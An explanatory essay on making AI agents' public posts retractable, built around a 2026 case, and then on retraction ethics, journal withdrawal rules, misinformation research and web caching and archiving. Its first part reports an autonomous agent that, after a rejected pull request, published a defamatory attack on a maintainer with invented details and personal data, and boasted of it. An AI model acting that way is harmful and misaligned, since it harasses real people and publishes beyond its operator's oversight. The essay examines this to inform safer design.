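# Designing AI agents whose public posts can be retracted

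## How an AI agent comes to publish something

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, some of which can post to the internet. Agents now publish blog posts, forum comments, wiki edits and code. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it accounts and instructions. Some operators read everything their agent writes before it is published, but others read nothing, so the first person to read a post may be a stranger or the person it is about. By then, search engines, archives and other people's computers may hold copies that the operator cannot delete, so retracting a post can involve much more than deleting the original.

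A language model by itself only produces text. A developer makes it an agent by adding a program that gives the model a task and a list of commands. The program reads what the model writes, runs any commands in it, and returns the results so the model can write the next step. This loop can go on for days. Unless someone has set the program to pause before publishing, it runs a command that puts a page on the public web the same way it runs one that saves a note on the operator's own disk.

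OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, spread quickly in early 2026. Scott Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that people install it on their own computers, give the agent a personality and leave it to run, sometimes for a week at a time. Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, one of these agents published an attack on him. The agent, its operator and Shambaugh all wrote about what happened, and their accounts make it fairly clear how a post gets from a model to the public.

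### A rejected change and a blog post

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. Outsiders propose changes to a project there by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Rathbun's pull request swapped one function for a faster one in three matplotlib files. By the agent's own measurement, this cut the operation's time from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, a 36% reduction.

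The request addressed a task labeled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) pointed out. Projects reserve these easy tasks for new contributors to learn on. Matplotlib also required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for any contribution. Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the task was meant for people.

Rathbun responded with a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's record, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up he had submitted, and used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy. It attributed his decision to insecurity and fear that AI would make him worthless, and said he was protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh wrote that the post also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web.

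### From draft to public page

In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent described all this as two hours' work and listed many of the commands it had run (Rathbun, 2026). Together with the operator's later statement, those commands are enough to follow the text step by step and see where a person could have intervened.

1. Before any draft existed, the operator had given the agent accounts of its own and told it to create a website and blog frequently. Rathbun's GitHub profile from that week lists a public repository, a project folder with its full history, for the agent's "personal website and blog". Had the operator made that repository private and kept the power to open it, the agent could have written as much as it liked without publishing a word.

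2. The agent looked up Shambaugh's contributions and wrote its draft as a text file. It was working on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator had walled off from their own personal data. Anyone with access to that machine could have deleted the file and left nothing to retract.

3. The agent ran the commands "git add" and "git commit", which record a file in the repository's history. The text was still on the operator's machine, but a person who wanted to be rid of it now had to remove it from the history as well.

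4. The agent ran "git push", which sent the new history to GitHub. Publication, in the sense of making content available to people or systems outside the operator's control, happened here, before there was a finished web page to look at. This was the last chance to keep the text private, and the obvious place for an approval gate, a point where the action waits until a person allows it.

5. GitHub Pages, a hosting service that serves websites from repositories, put the post on the web. The operator could still edit or delete both the page and the file behind it. They made up the source copy, meaning the copy that remains under the publisher's control.

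6. The agent commented on the closed pull request, addressed Shambaugh by his account name and linked to the post. Until then a reader would have had to come across the blog. Now everyone following the discussion had the address.

Any copy that a reader, search engine or archive saved after the push was an outside copy, held by somebody else. Deleting the source copy does not affect it.

The agent did retract one thing that day, its first comment, which contained a wrong address. It deleted the comment and posted a new one with a working link. So it could withdraw what it published, and it used that ability to make sure people could find the attack. It listed having made the post "a permanent public record" among its achievements.

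Once the post was up, few other people could do anything about it. Shambaugh had no access to the agent's website. Maintainers can hide comments on their own project's pages (the agent complained in the post that he had done this to other bots), but hiding the comment that linked to the post would not have taken the post down. No AI company was well placed to intervene either, because the operator switched between models from several providers and none of them saw everything the agent was doing.

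A GitHub spokesperson told The Register that people may set up "machine accounts" as long as the holder takes responsibility for what the account does (*AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, 2026). GitHub does not specify whether the holder must provide a working public address or answer complaints. The Register wrote to the email address attached to the bot's account and had received no reply by the time it published.

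### The apology and the operator

Other matplotlib developers objected in the pull request, and within about a day the agent published an apology, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It wrote, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer," and promised to read projects' guidelines and comment only on the work. The apology was a separate post, and the attack appears to have stayed online.

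Accounts differ on whether the attack stayed online after the apology. The Register reported that someone had taken it down, though it could not tell who, and that the version in the repository's history was still readable. A few days later, Mossdorf reported in *WTF*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the post was still accessible. Shambaugh, who had the most reason to check, also treated it as never having come down. The agent had saved the post in two folders because it was unsure which one its website used, so one address may have failed while another worked, but that is a guess.

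Shambaugh meanwhile collected the account's public activity on GitHub, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. In the third post of his series on The Shamblog, he reported that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. No person could have typed all of that, but in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview for an actuarial magazine, Shambaugh conceded to Weiss that the attack took up only an hour or two and that someone might have steered the agent for part of the time.

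The operator then came forward anonymously in a statement, much of which Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and said they gave the agent very little guidance. Most messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "any blog updates?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

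According to the statement, the agent had a blog because the operator wanted to read about its work there instead of receiving messages from it. A private report to the operator would have served the same purpose, and an intemperate one would not have embarrassed anyone. With the blog, the operator could see each post no earlier than everyone else.

The agent's character came from a plain text file called SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The version the operator shared contained nothing about when to publish or about naming real people.

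The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the conditional apology the operator later gave: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

### How much of it was the agent's doing

Nobody can check the operator's story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone instructing it, reviewing the text or approving it. He put the chance that the operator directed the attack, or watched it take shape and approved it, at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an agent at 5%.

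His evidence for autonomy included the long run of activity, the speed at which posts of about a thousand words appeared, and their factual errors. The writing also differed, since the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. He also cited the attack staying up after the apology, since a person paying attention would probably have removed it. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and has shown no logs. A human impostor was also possible, since nothing like this had happened before and an early study from Tsinghua University had estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

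Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the rest of us whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the post, because easy, untraceable harassment is a danger either way. It matters more to anyone designing an agent. Requiring a person to read each post first might well have stopped the attack if the agent acted alone, but an operator who wanted the post would have approved it.

Even the 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, or the agent may have made the file more combative over time, since OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to edit it. Some lines contain grammatical slips typical of a human, while others read like a model's prose. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added. Earlier versions of the file might have shown who wrote what, and Shambaugh had publicly asked for its history before the operator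 came forward.

The operator published a file said to contain the agent's current instructions. According to a notice on the agent's GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Any logs, drafts and older instructions on the machine were deleted with it.

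Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down. Although he worried about what the attack might do to him, he had also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record of the episode would remain. He had imagined a future employer asking a chatbot to review his application, and the chatbot finding the post and reporting that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

### What could have been taken back, and what should have been kept

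Like Rathbun, an agent called TomWikiAssist aired a grievance that spring. It had been writing Wikipedia articles, and after the site's volunteer editors blocked it in March 2026, it used a GitHub-hosted blog and Moltbook to complain about its treatment, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reported that the agent's operator said he might have suggested the subject, so the posts may have been prompted.

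Many other people could set up agents like these. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the free software they run on had already reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers by February 2026, and that no central party could shut the agents down.

In the Rathbun case, the operator could have removed the page, the file behind it and the comment that linked to it at any time during those six days. That would not have removed the passages that Shambaugh and the press had already quoted, or the Ars Technica article, which added AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never spoken.

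Shambaugh wanted the account preserved, even though he had the best reason to want the attack gone. Somebody should also have kept the records that might have shown who was responsible for the attack, but they were on a machine that only the operator controlled, and the operator wiped it.

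## What a retraction is, and what it does to readers

An operator who wants to take back an agent's post may have any of five aims. Suppose an agent on a help forum recommends a database setting that speeds up searches, but does not mention that the setting also switches off backups.

1. The operator deletes the source copy, the forum post itself. People who already changed the setting still have no backups, the forum's notification emails still contain the advice, and nobody has learned that it was bad.

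2. The operator gets an outside copy removed, by persuading another site that republishes forum threads to drop this one. The original post stays up, and the operator still thinks the advice is good.

3. The operator declares that they no longer stand behind the text, in a note on their own website. Few people visit the site, so new readers keep finding the post and following it.

4. Someone informs the people who read it. A forum moderator spots the problem and messages everyone in the thread, while the operator goes on defending the advice.

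5. Someone undoes what readers did because of the post. The makers of the database release an update that turns backups on again whatever the setting. The data is safe, though the post is still up and its readers have heard nothing.

Only the declaration is a retraction, a public statement that the publisher no longer stands behind a publication.

Print publishers, too, can remove a text without reaching the people who read it. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* reports that New York University Press pulled a book from the market and destroyed its remaining stock because the author had mistakenly attributed a passage from a court ruling to Michael Behe, a biochemist. People who had already bought the book still had copies containing the false quotation.

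### Canceling a commitment

Philosophers of language treat retraction as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like making a promise or giving an order. A person who asserts that a bridge is safe commits to giving reasons for it if asked. On John MacFarlane's account in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), retracting the assertion ends that commitment, but it doesn't change the fact that the person made the assertion.

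Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!* (2024), extends the idea from assertions to promises, orders, apologies and awards. She defines retraction as a speech act that ends the "normative effects" of an earlier one, meaning the rights and duties it created. While an assertion stands, hearers may demand reasons for it and may repeat it on the speaker's authority. After a retraction they may do neither. The change applies only from the retraction onward, so the assertion stays on the record and was binding until then. Its causal effects also survive, so someone it angered may stay angry.

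Caponetto separates retraction from two other ways of going back on what one has said. In an amendment, the speaker changes part of the statement and leaves the rest in force, as a publisher does in a correction. An annulment shows that the act was never valid, as when a couple learns that a fake priest married them. Operators may need all three. If a thief steals an agent's password and posts under its name, the operator never made the statement and has nothing to retract. The honest course is to disown the post and explain how it got there.

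An apology also differs from a retraction, because it addresses an earlier statement without canceling it. After admitting that it had "crossed a line," MJ Rathbun could consistently have gone on believing and saying that Shambaugh was a hypocrite. Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction* (2023), adds that people apologize to someone in particular but retract for everyone. A speaker cannot take a claim back from one person and keep using it with others.

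According to some older accounts, a person who retracts a claim must accept its opposite. Kukla rejects this because people can retract a claim they still believe if they no longer want to answer for it. This helps an operator, who can retract an agent's accusation the same afternoon even though finding out whether it is true may take weeks.

Philosophers disagree about when a speaker ought to retract. Someone who doesn't know where their keys are says the keys might be in the car, then finds them in the kitchen. MacFarlane's theory requires the speaker to retract that statement, because it is false given what they now know. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili reviewed the experiments and found that ordinary people don't require this. So if an agent reports on Monday that a program might contain a bug, and the program turns out on Tuesday to be fine, the agent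 probably owes its readers an update rather than a retraction.

They also disagree about how much depends on the audience. For Caponetto, a retraction must be addressed to the relevant audience, who must recognize it as one. A philosopher who has published a claim cannot retract it by telling a friend in a bar. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats a retraction as a proposal, which hearers can reject. Kukla objects that on this view a person who said "I retract" would not yet have retracted anything, but agrees that a retraction needs enough acceptance to stop the original from circulating with its old force. On all these accounts, the operator who confessed on a little-visited website made a poor retraction, because the people who needed to know were in the forum.

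### Whether the agent or the operator retracts

Caponetto holds that people can retract only their own speech acts. A parent who announces "He takes it back" after a child's rude remark is inviting the child to retract it. An organization can retract its own speech acts through someone who wasn't in office when it made them. Amnesty International gave Aung San Suu Kyi an award in 2009, and in 2018 Kumi Naidoo, who had not been in office in 2009, signed the letter withdrawing it. This fits the rule because Amnesty was the speaker both times, and Naidoo spoke for it.

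If an agent is its operator's spokesperson in this sense, the operator can retract whatever it posts or authorize another agent to do so, even one running on a different model. An operator who gives an agent an account and tells it to blog has largely made it a spokesperson, whether or not they read the posts.

The harder case is an agent that posts its own opinions under its own name, for an operator who denies any part in them. On Caponetto's account of academic journals, a journal that retracts a paper withdraws its own act of publishing it, while the author remains committed to the claims. An operator can likewise withdraw a post without ever having held the opinion in it. It is unclear who, if anyone, still holds the opinion after that.

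The agent can say that it retracts the accusation, but speakers who retract also have to behave accordingly afterward, and an agent may start its next session with no memory of having retracted anything. If it then repeats the accusation, Caponetto would call the retraction defective, and Kukla would say that it had failed. An operator can reduce this risk by writing the retraction into the instructions or notes that the agent reads at the start of each session. The operator also has to carry the retraction over when changing models, because the agent can't be relied on to do so.

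Retracting a statement also means admitting that one made it. After the attack on Shambaugh, Rathbun posted a comment, quoted on The Shamblog, arguing that an operator who gives guidance only after an incident bears less responsibility. It added that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a line to its prompt. Shambaugh thought the comment, which also claimed that the agent had deployed itself, was too confused to rely on. Still, an agent and operator who blame each other can leave a victim with nobody to ask for a retraction. It seems safest to name the operator as responsible for the account before the first post. The agent can then draft and post retractions in the operator's name.

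### How scholarly publishers withdraw a text

Academic journals have the most developed rules for retractions. Most reputable ones base their procedures on guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which issued a third version of its retraction guidelines in August 2025, according to Journal Metrics. Journals usually leave the paper in place and mark it as retracted. Under JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, retracted articles should stay online, and every online source should identify them as retracted. The guidelines allow full removal only in extremely limited cases, such as when an article is defamatory, violates someone's privacy or is the subject of a court order.

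The requirements for notices in the second version of COPE's *Retraction Guidelines*, which the 2025 text replaced, would suit an agent's operator well. The publisher should issue the notice promptly, link it to the article, make it free to read, and state who is retracting and why, in factual language that isn't inflammatory. When a publisher retracts many papers at once after organized fraud, the 2025 version adds that each notice should tell readers the article is one of a group affected by the same manipulation, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. An operator whose agent has made the same mistake in two hundred posts could do the same, since someone who finds one of them has no other way to learn about the rest.

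COPE also has a notice for doubtful cases, the expression of concern. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines*, journals can use one when concerns are credible but the evidence of misconduct is inconclusive, or during an investigation. This lets journals warn readers before deciding whether to retract the paper.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, follow similar rules. On arXiv, the main server for physics and mathematics, authors can delete a submission until the site announces it. After that they can only withdraw it, a process described in *Withdrawing an article*. Withdrawal creates a new version of the paper, which visitors see first. This version names who withdrew the paper, gives the reason, and has no download link. The earlier versions stay in the submission history under a withdrawal banner, and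 anyone can still read them in full. *Submission Version Availability* explains that arXiv treats every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record. By September 2024, arXiv held more than 14,000 withdrawn papers.

The servers also distinguish withdrawing a paper from correcting it. arXiv does not accept a withdrawal from an author who only wants to update a paper. *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), from the biology server bioRxiv, likewise tells authors to post a revised version if they only need to correct something. Withdrawal is for flaws that other researchers need to know about before they use or cite the work.

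When a journal retracts the published version of a paper, SSRN, a server owned by the publisher Elsevier, may withdraw the preprint too. Under its *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy* (2024), it then removes the PDF and the abstract and leaves a notice. arXiv's rule is better for a faulty proof, because readers can check the error themselves instead of relying on a notice. But the same rule would keep an attack on a named person available, which is presumably why journals make exceptions for defamation and privacy.

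### Two withdrawals in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, written by an internal AI model and covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

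OpenAI announced the withdrawals in the same repository and attached a notice to each paper explaining the gap. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. A spokesperson quoted in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, said the company tries to correct errors and withdraws a paper if it cannot repair it. Preprint servers make a similar distinction between revising and withdrawing.

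The model wrote the manuscripts, but OpenAI withdrew them, much as Naidoo withdrew Amnesty's award. OpenAI could retract them without claiming that the theorems were false, because a true theorem can have a broken proof. Since OpenAI had published all three papers, it could trace the error from one to the others. Any outside mathematician who had started building on them that day had to come across the notice to learn of the retraction. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that the cascade did not surprise him and that he expected people to find more errors.

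The technology site Ars Technica handled its withdrawal less well at first. Its story about the attack on Shambaugh, the one with the invented quotations, went up at 2:40 p.m. on February 13, 2026 and came down at 4:22 p.m. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) reproduces the notice and dates it to the same day. The notice gave those times, but the only reason it gave was that the story "did not meet our standards". A reporter who followed the link two days later got an error page, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, so at least some readers who looked for the story found no explanation.

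That Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a separate note acknowledging that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. He called this a serious failure and apologized to Shambaugh. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, then explained that he had been working with a fever when an AI tool for extracting quotations failed, and that he had turned to ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog, which he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

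Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had asked Ars to restore the article's full text and state the specific reason for retracting it. The first notice had identified the article and who was retracting it, but left the reason unclear. Shambaugh worried that people would take the vague notice to mean that the story of the AI agent was false, and wrote that some already had. His request comes close to COPE's rules, under which a retracted article stays up, marked as retracted, with the reason attached.

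He still treated the episode as an example of accountability working. Readers knew who had published the false quotations, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under Fisher's note. Ars later dismissed Edwards, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. When Shambaugh wrote, nobody had yet come forward to take responsibility for Rathbun's post.

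### What readers go on believing

People may keep using retracted information even when they have read and understood the retraction and still remember it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in a closet where the fire had apparently started. A later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many participants still mentioned the paint and the gas, including people who could recall the correction.

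An immediate correction worked no better than one that came later in the series. Participants relied on the paint and gas much less when the correction came with evidence pointing to arson, which gave them another cause for the fire. This is probably because an empty closet alone leaves the explosions unexplained, and readers find a discredited explanation more useful than having none.

Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers replicated the effect online in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* (2019). They found it whether people typed their own answers or chose from a list, and found it again in a preregistered study with 323 participants.

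How much influence false information keeps after a correction is much less certain. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020), Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, the remaining influence was slight and barely distinguishable from none (r = −0.05, p = .045). In *Debunking* (2017), Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and estimated the remaining influence at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The two teams pooled different sets of studies. Given this disagreement, it would be unwise to promise the target of a false post either that a correction will repair the damage or that it won't.

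Attacks on people can also do damage that a correction doesn't undo. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson tested false negative claims about politicians in three experiments. Even when participants accepted an immediate correction, they still thought less of the politician than they otherwise would have. Shambaugh could persuade every reader that he was not a hypocrite, and some might still like him less.

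Some readers also don't believe the retraction, as Andrea O'Rear and Gabriel Radvansky found in *Failure to accept retractions* (2020). This can be reasonable. Someone who sees an anonymous agent post an accusation and withdraw it the next day has little reason to trust the second post more than the first, and may suspect that somebody applied pressure.

Several features of a correction do seem to help:

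- It gives another explanation for whatever the false claim explained, as in the arson version of the warehouse story.
- It repeats the claim that it corrects. Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky found in *Reminders and repetition of misinformation* (2017) that retractions which did so worked better than ones which avoided mentioning it. Many people had feared the opposite.
- It comes from the source of the false claim. Walter and Tukachinsky found such corrections more successful, along with ones that were coherent and fitted the audience's worldview.
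- It comes early. In the same meta-analysis, corrections did worse after a delay or after people had met the false claim several times. Johnson and Seifert found no cost to waiting, but their delay lasted only a few messages.

Warnings can help as well. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and David Tang told participants in advance how the effect works, which reduced it. A vaguer warning reduced it less. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation reduced it more than the warning alone, though some influence remained. A banner above a withdrawn text, like arXiv's, does warn people before they read it, but a bare "withdrawn" is probably closer to the vaguer warning.

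For the database post, this suggests a reply in the same thread, from the same account, on the day someone notices the problem. The reply would name the setting, tell readers that it switches off backups, and ask them to change it back. It would also explain why the searches were slow and offer a safe way to speed them up, because otherwise readers with slow databases would have a good reason to keep the setting.

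### Papers that people cite after retraction

Scholars cite the work they rely on, so we can see outside the laboratory how retraction affects the use of a paper. In *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and found that retraction cut a paper's yearly citations by about 65%.

The citations that remain rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, a biomedical index, and 13,252 passages that cited them after retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors mostly cited the papers the same way others had before the retraction.

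One falsified trial shows how long this can last. It reported that omega-3 fatty acids helped patients with lung disease, and its journal retracted it in 2008. Schneider and three colleagues tracked its citations through 2019 in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (2020). Of the 112 later citations they could read in context, 107 did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those described the trial in some detail. Chatbots also answer questions from retracted papers, sometimes without a warning, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

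Popular papers can gather many citations before they are retracted. A study claiming that ChatGPT has large benefits for learning appeared in a Springer Nature journal in May 2025 and had hundreds of citations when the publisher withdrew it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The publisher can mark the study as retracted on its own page, but each citing author has to decide whether to change their paper.

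In *A randomized trial alerting authors* (2022), Alison Avenell and colleagues tested whether telling those authors directly would help. They identified 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that cited 27 retracted trials, and judged that the findings of 45 of these publications would probably change without the retracted data. They emailed the authors up to three times, copying in coauthors or the editor in randomly assigned cases. About half of the authors replied. A year later, only nine of the 88 publications had carried a notice about the problem.

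## How web pages are copied by caches, archives and crawlers

Suppose an agent that writes a neighborhood news blog confuses two shops with similar names and reports, at 9:00 on a Monday, that a local bakery has failed its hygiene inspection. The operator notices the mistake at noon on Tuesday and deletes the post from the blog's server. By then, other people's machines may hold copies that will last anywhere from ten minutes to decades. The bakery's owner, who never had access to the blog, can ask for very few of them to be removed.

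| Copy | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What removes it | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser cache | Each reader | Minutes to a year | Expiry, or the reader clearing it | Only the reader can act |
| Delivery-network cache | The network company | Usually minutes to days | Expiry or a purge | The site's operator |
| Feed reader | The subscriber or a reading service | Often indefinitely | Sometimes a replacement entry | The site's operator, by changing the feed |
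| Search result | The search company | Until the crawler returns | An error at the address, or a removal request | The site's owner, or anyone once the text is gone |
| Wayback Machine | The Internet Archive | Indefinitely | Exclusion after staff review | Mainly whoever controlled the site or account |
| Bulk crawl | Common Crawl and everyone who downloaded it | Indefinitely | Filtering hides the page but leaves it in the files | The site's owner |
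| Training set | AI developers and other downloaders | Indefinitely | A new edition without the page | No general route |
| Trained model | The developer, or anyone with the weights | As long as people use the model | Retraining | No general route |

### Caches

A web server sends a few lines of instructions for the receiving software ahead of each page. One of them, Cache-Control, can set how many seconds a copy of the page may be reused. GitHub Pages, which hosted Rathbun's blog, has long used "max-age=600", which lets a browser show the same copy for ten minutes without contacting the server again. After that, the browser normally has to check with the server. If the page hasn't changed, the server confirms this in a short reply, and the browser can use its copy for another ten minutes. If the operator has deleted the page, the server returns an error, either 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone"),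 and the browser stops showing the old copy.

Many sites also pay a content delivery network, a company with servers in many cities, to keep copies close to readers. The network sends the copy's age along with the page, so a browser that receives a nine-minute-old copy with a ten-minute lifetime can keep it for only one more minute. If the blog set a ten-minute lifetime and every cache followed the rules, the last cached copy of the bakery post would expire at 12:10 on Tuesday.

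The operator can also send the network a purge request for that address, which usually clears the network's copies within seconds but doesn't remove copies in readers' browsers. Sites often let browsers keep images for a year, so a photo of the bakery could stay in someone's browser that long, though only that person would see it.

If the server sets no lifetime for a page, caches estimate one, commonly as a tenth of the time since the page last changed. The bakery post was 27 hours old when the operator deleted it, so a cache might keep it for just under three hours. The same rule gives ten days for a page last edited 100 days ago. Deleting the page and leaving the server running is better than switching off the whole server, since some delivery networks go on serving an expired copy when they can't reach the original.

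Caches mostly hold pages that people are reading, but crawlers also visit pages that hardly anyone reads. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, reports that bots account for 35% of page views at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The bots fetch obscure pages in bulk, and Wikimedia has to send these from its central servers. An agent's blog with three readers may have almost no cached copies and still end up in several archives.

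A cache's copy is useful only while it matches the original. An archive stores each copy under its address and date, so that people can still see the earlier version after the original has changed. Suppose both check the bakery post on Tuesday afternoon and get an error. The cache discards its copy, while the archive keeps Monday's copy and may add a record that the page was missing on Tuesday.

### Feed readers

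Many blogs publish a feed, a file that lists the latest posts and often includes their full text. Programs called feed readers download this file every hour or so and save new entries in their own databases. When the operator deletes the bakery post, it disappears from the feed, but feed readers generally keep entries that are missing from it, because every post eventually drops off the list as newer ones are added. A 2012 extension to Atom, a common feed format, lets a site announce deletions, but few programs seem to support it.

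The operator will probably do better to leave the entry in the feed under the same identifier and replace its text with a retraction, because many feed readers overwrite a saved entry when its text changes. Subscribers who had already read about the bakery may never reopen the entry, but those who hadn't would see the retraction instead.

### Search results

A search engine stores the text of a page to match it against searches, and shows a few lines of that text (the snippet) under the link. After the operator deletes the post, the result keeps appearing until the search engine's crawler returns and gets an error. For a small blog, this may take days or weeks.

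The operator can hide the page sooner with Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, which only verified site owners can use. Requests usually take up to a day, and a successful one hides the address from Google's results for about six months. The page can reappear after that unless the operator has deleted it, put it behind a password or added a "noindex" tag, which is a request for search engines to leave it out. Google warns against relying on robots.txt, the file used to request that crawlers stay away. A crawler that obeys the file never opens the page, so it cannot detect that the page is gone.

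The bakery's owner would have to use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool*, which is for people who don't own the site. It works only if the page is gone or has changed significantly. If the page still exists, she may have to supply a word or two from the snippet that no longer appear on the page. The tool would help her remove the leftover result on Tuesday afternoon, but Google would have refused her request on Monday, when the post was still up. She would then have had to try Google's separate procedures for harmful or personal information or, in some countries, a legal right to erasure.

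Removing the result also means that someone who half remembers the story and searches for the bakery will find nothing to correct it. The operator could instead put a retraction at the old address, so that the search result leads to it, and use another option in the Removals tool to clear the old snippet until Google has read the new text.

Google used to let anyone open its stored copy of a page. In April 2024 its help text still offered to clear the "cached copy", but Google now mentions only the snippet. In September 2024 it began linking to the Wayback Machine from its background information about search results. A reader who wants the old version of a page is therefore now likely to get it from an archive, where Google's removal tools have no effect.

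### The Wayback Machine

The Wayback Machine is a public collection of old web pages run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. Fines Schlumberger reports that the Archive and its partners save more than a billion addresses a day, and that the collection passed a trillion pages in October 2025. Anyone can also enter an address to save a page immediately. People who find an outrageous post often do this before complaining about it.

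Until 2017, the Internet Archive followed robots.txt even for pages it had already saved, so site owners could remove those pages from public view by editing that file. According to Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, owners now have to email a request with the web addresses, the dates they want excluded and the dates when they controlled the site or account. Staff review each request but don't guarantee that they will grant it.

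The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* requires a person to show that they controlled the domain name, the hosting account or the user account that posted the material during the period in question. Being mentioned by name is "typically not sufficient". The bakery's owner can write in and explain, but the operator has a much better chance. An operator who deletes the agent's accounts may find it harder to prove control afterward, and one as anonymous as Rathbun's might have to give up some of that anonymity. If the Archive agrees to the request, the public can no longer open the copies in the Wayback Machine, though the Archive may still keep them.

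An archive may not hold a copy of a post, so the operator should look up the post's address before asking for a copy to be excluded. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and that about a quarter of the pages it sampled across the decade had vanished. According to the Internet Archive, its data scientist Sawood Alam found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages.

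New copies of some sites have also become rarer. Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine in 2025. The New York Times had blocked one of the Archive's crawlers since 2021, and late in 2025 it imposed what Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, called a "hard block". By April 2026, 241 sites were blocking the crawler, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites that limited the Archive's access, as reported in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The Guardian still allows the crawler but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

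These publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive. Graham calls the fear understandable but unfounded, and none of the publishers that Nieman Lab spoke to could name a company that had done so. But The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training sets.

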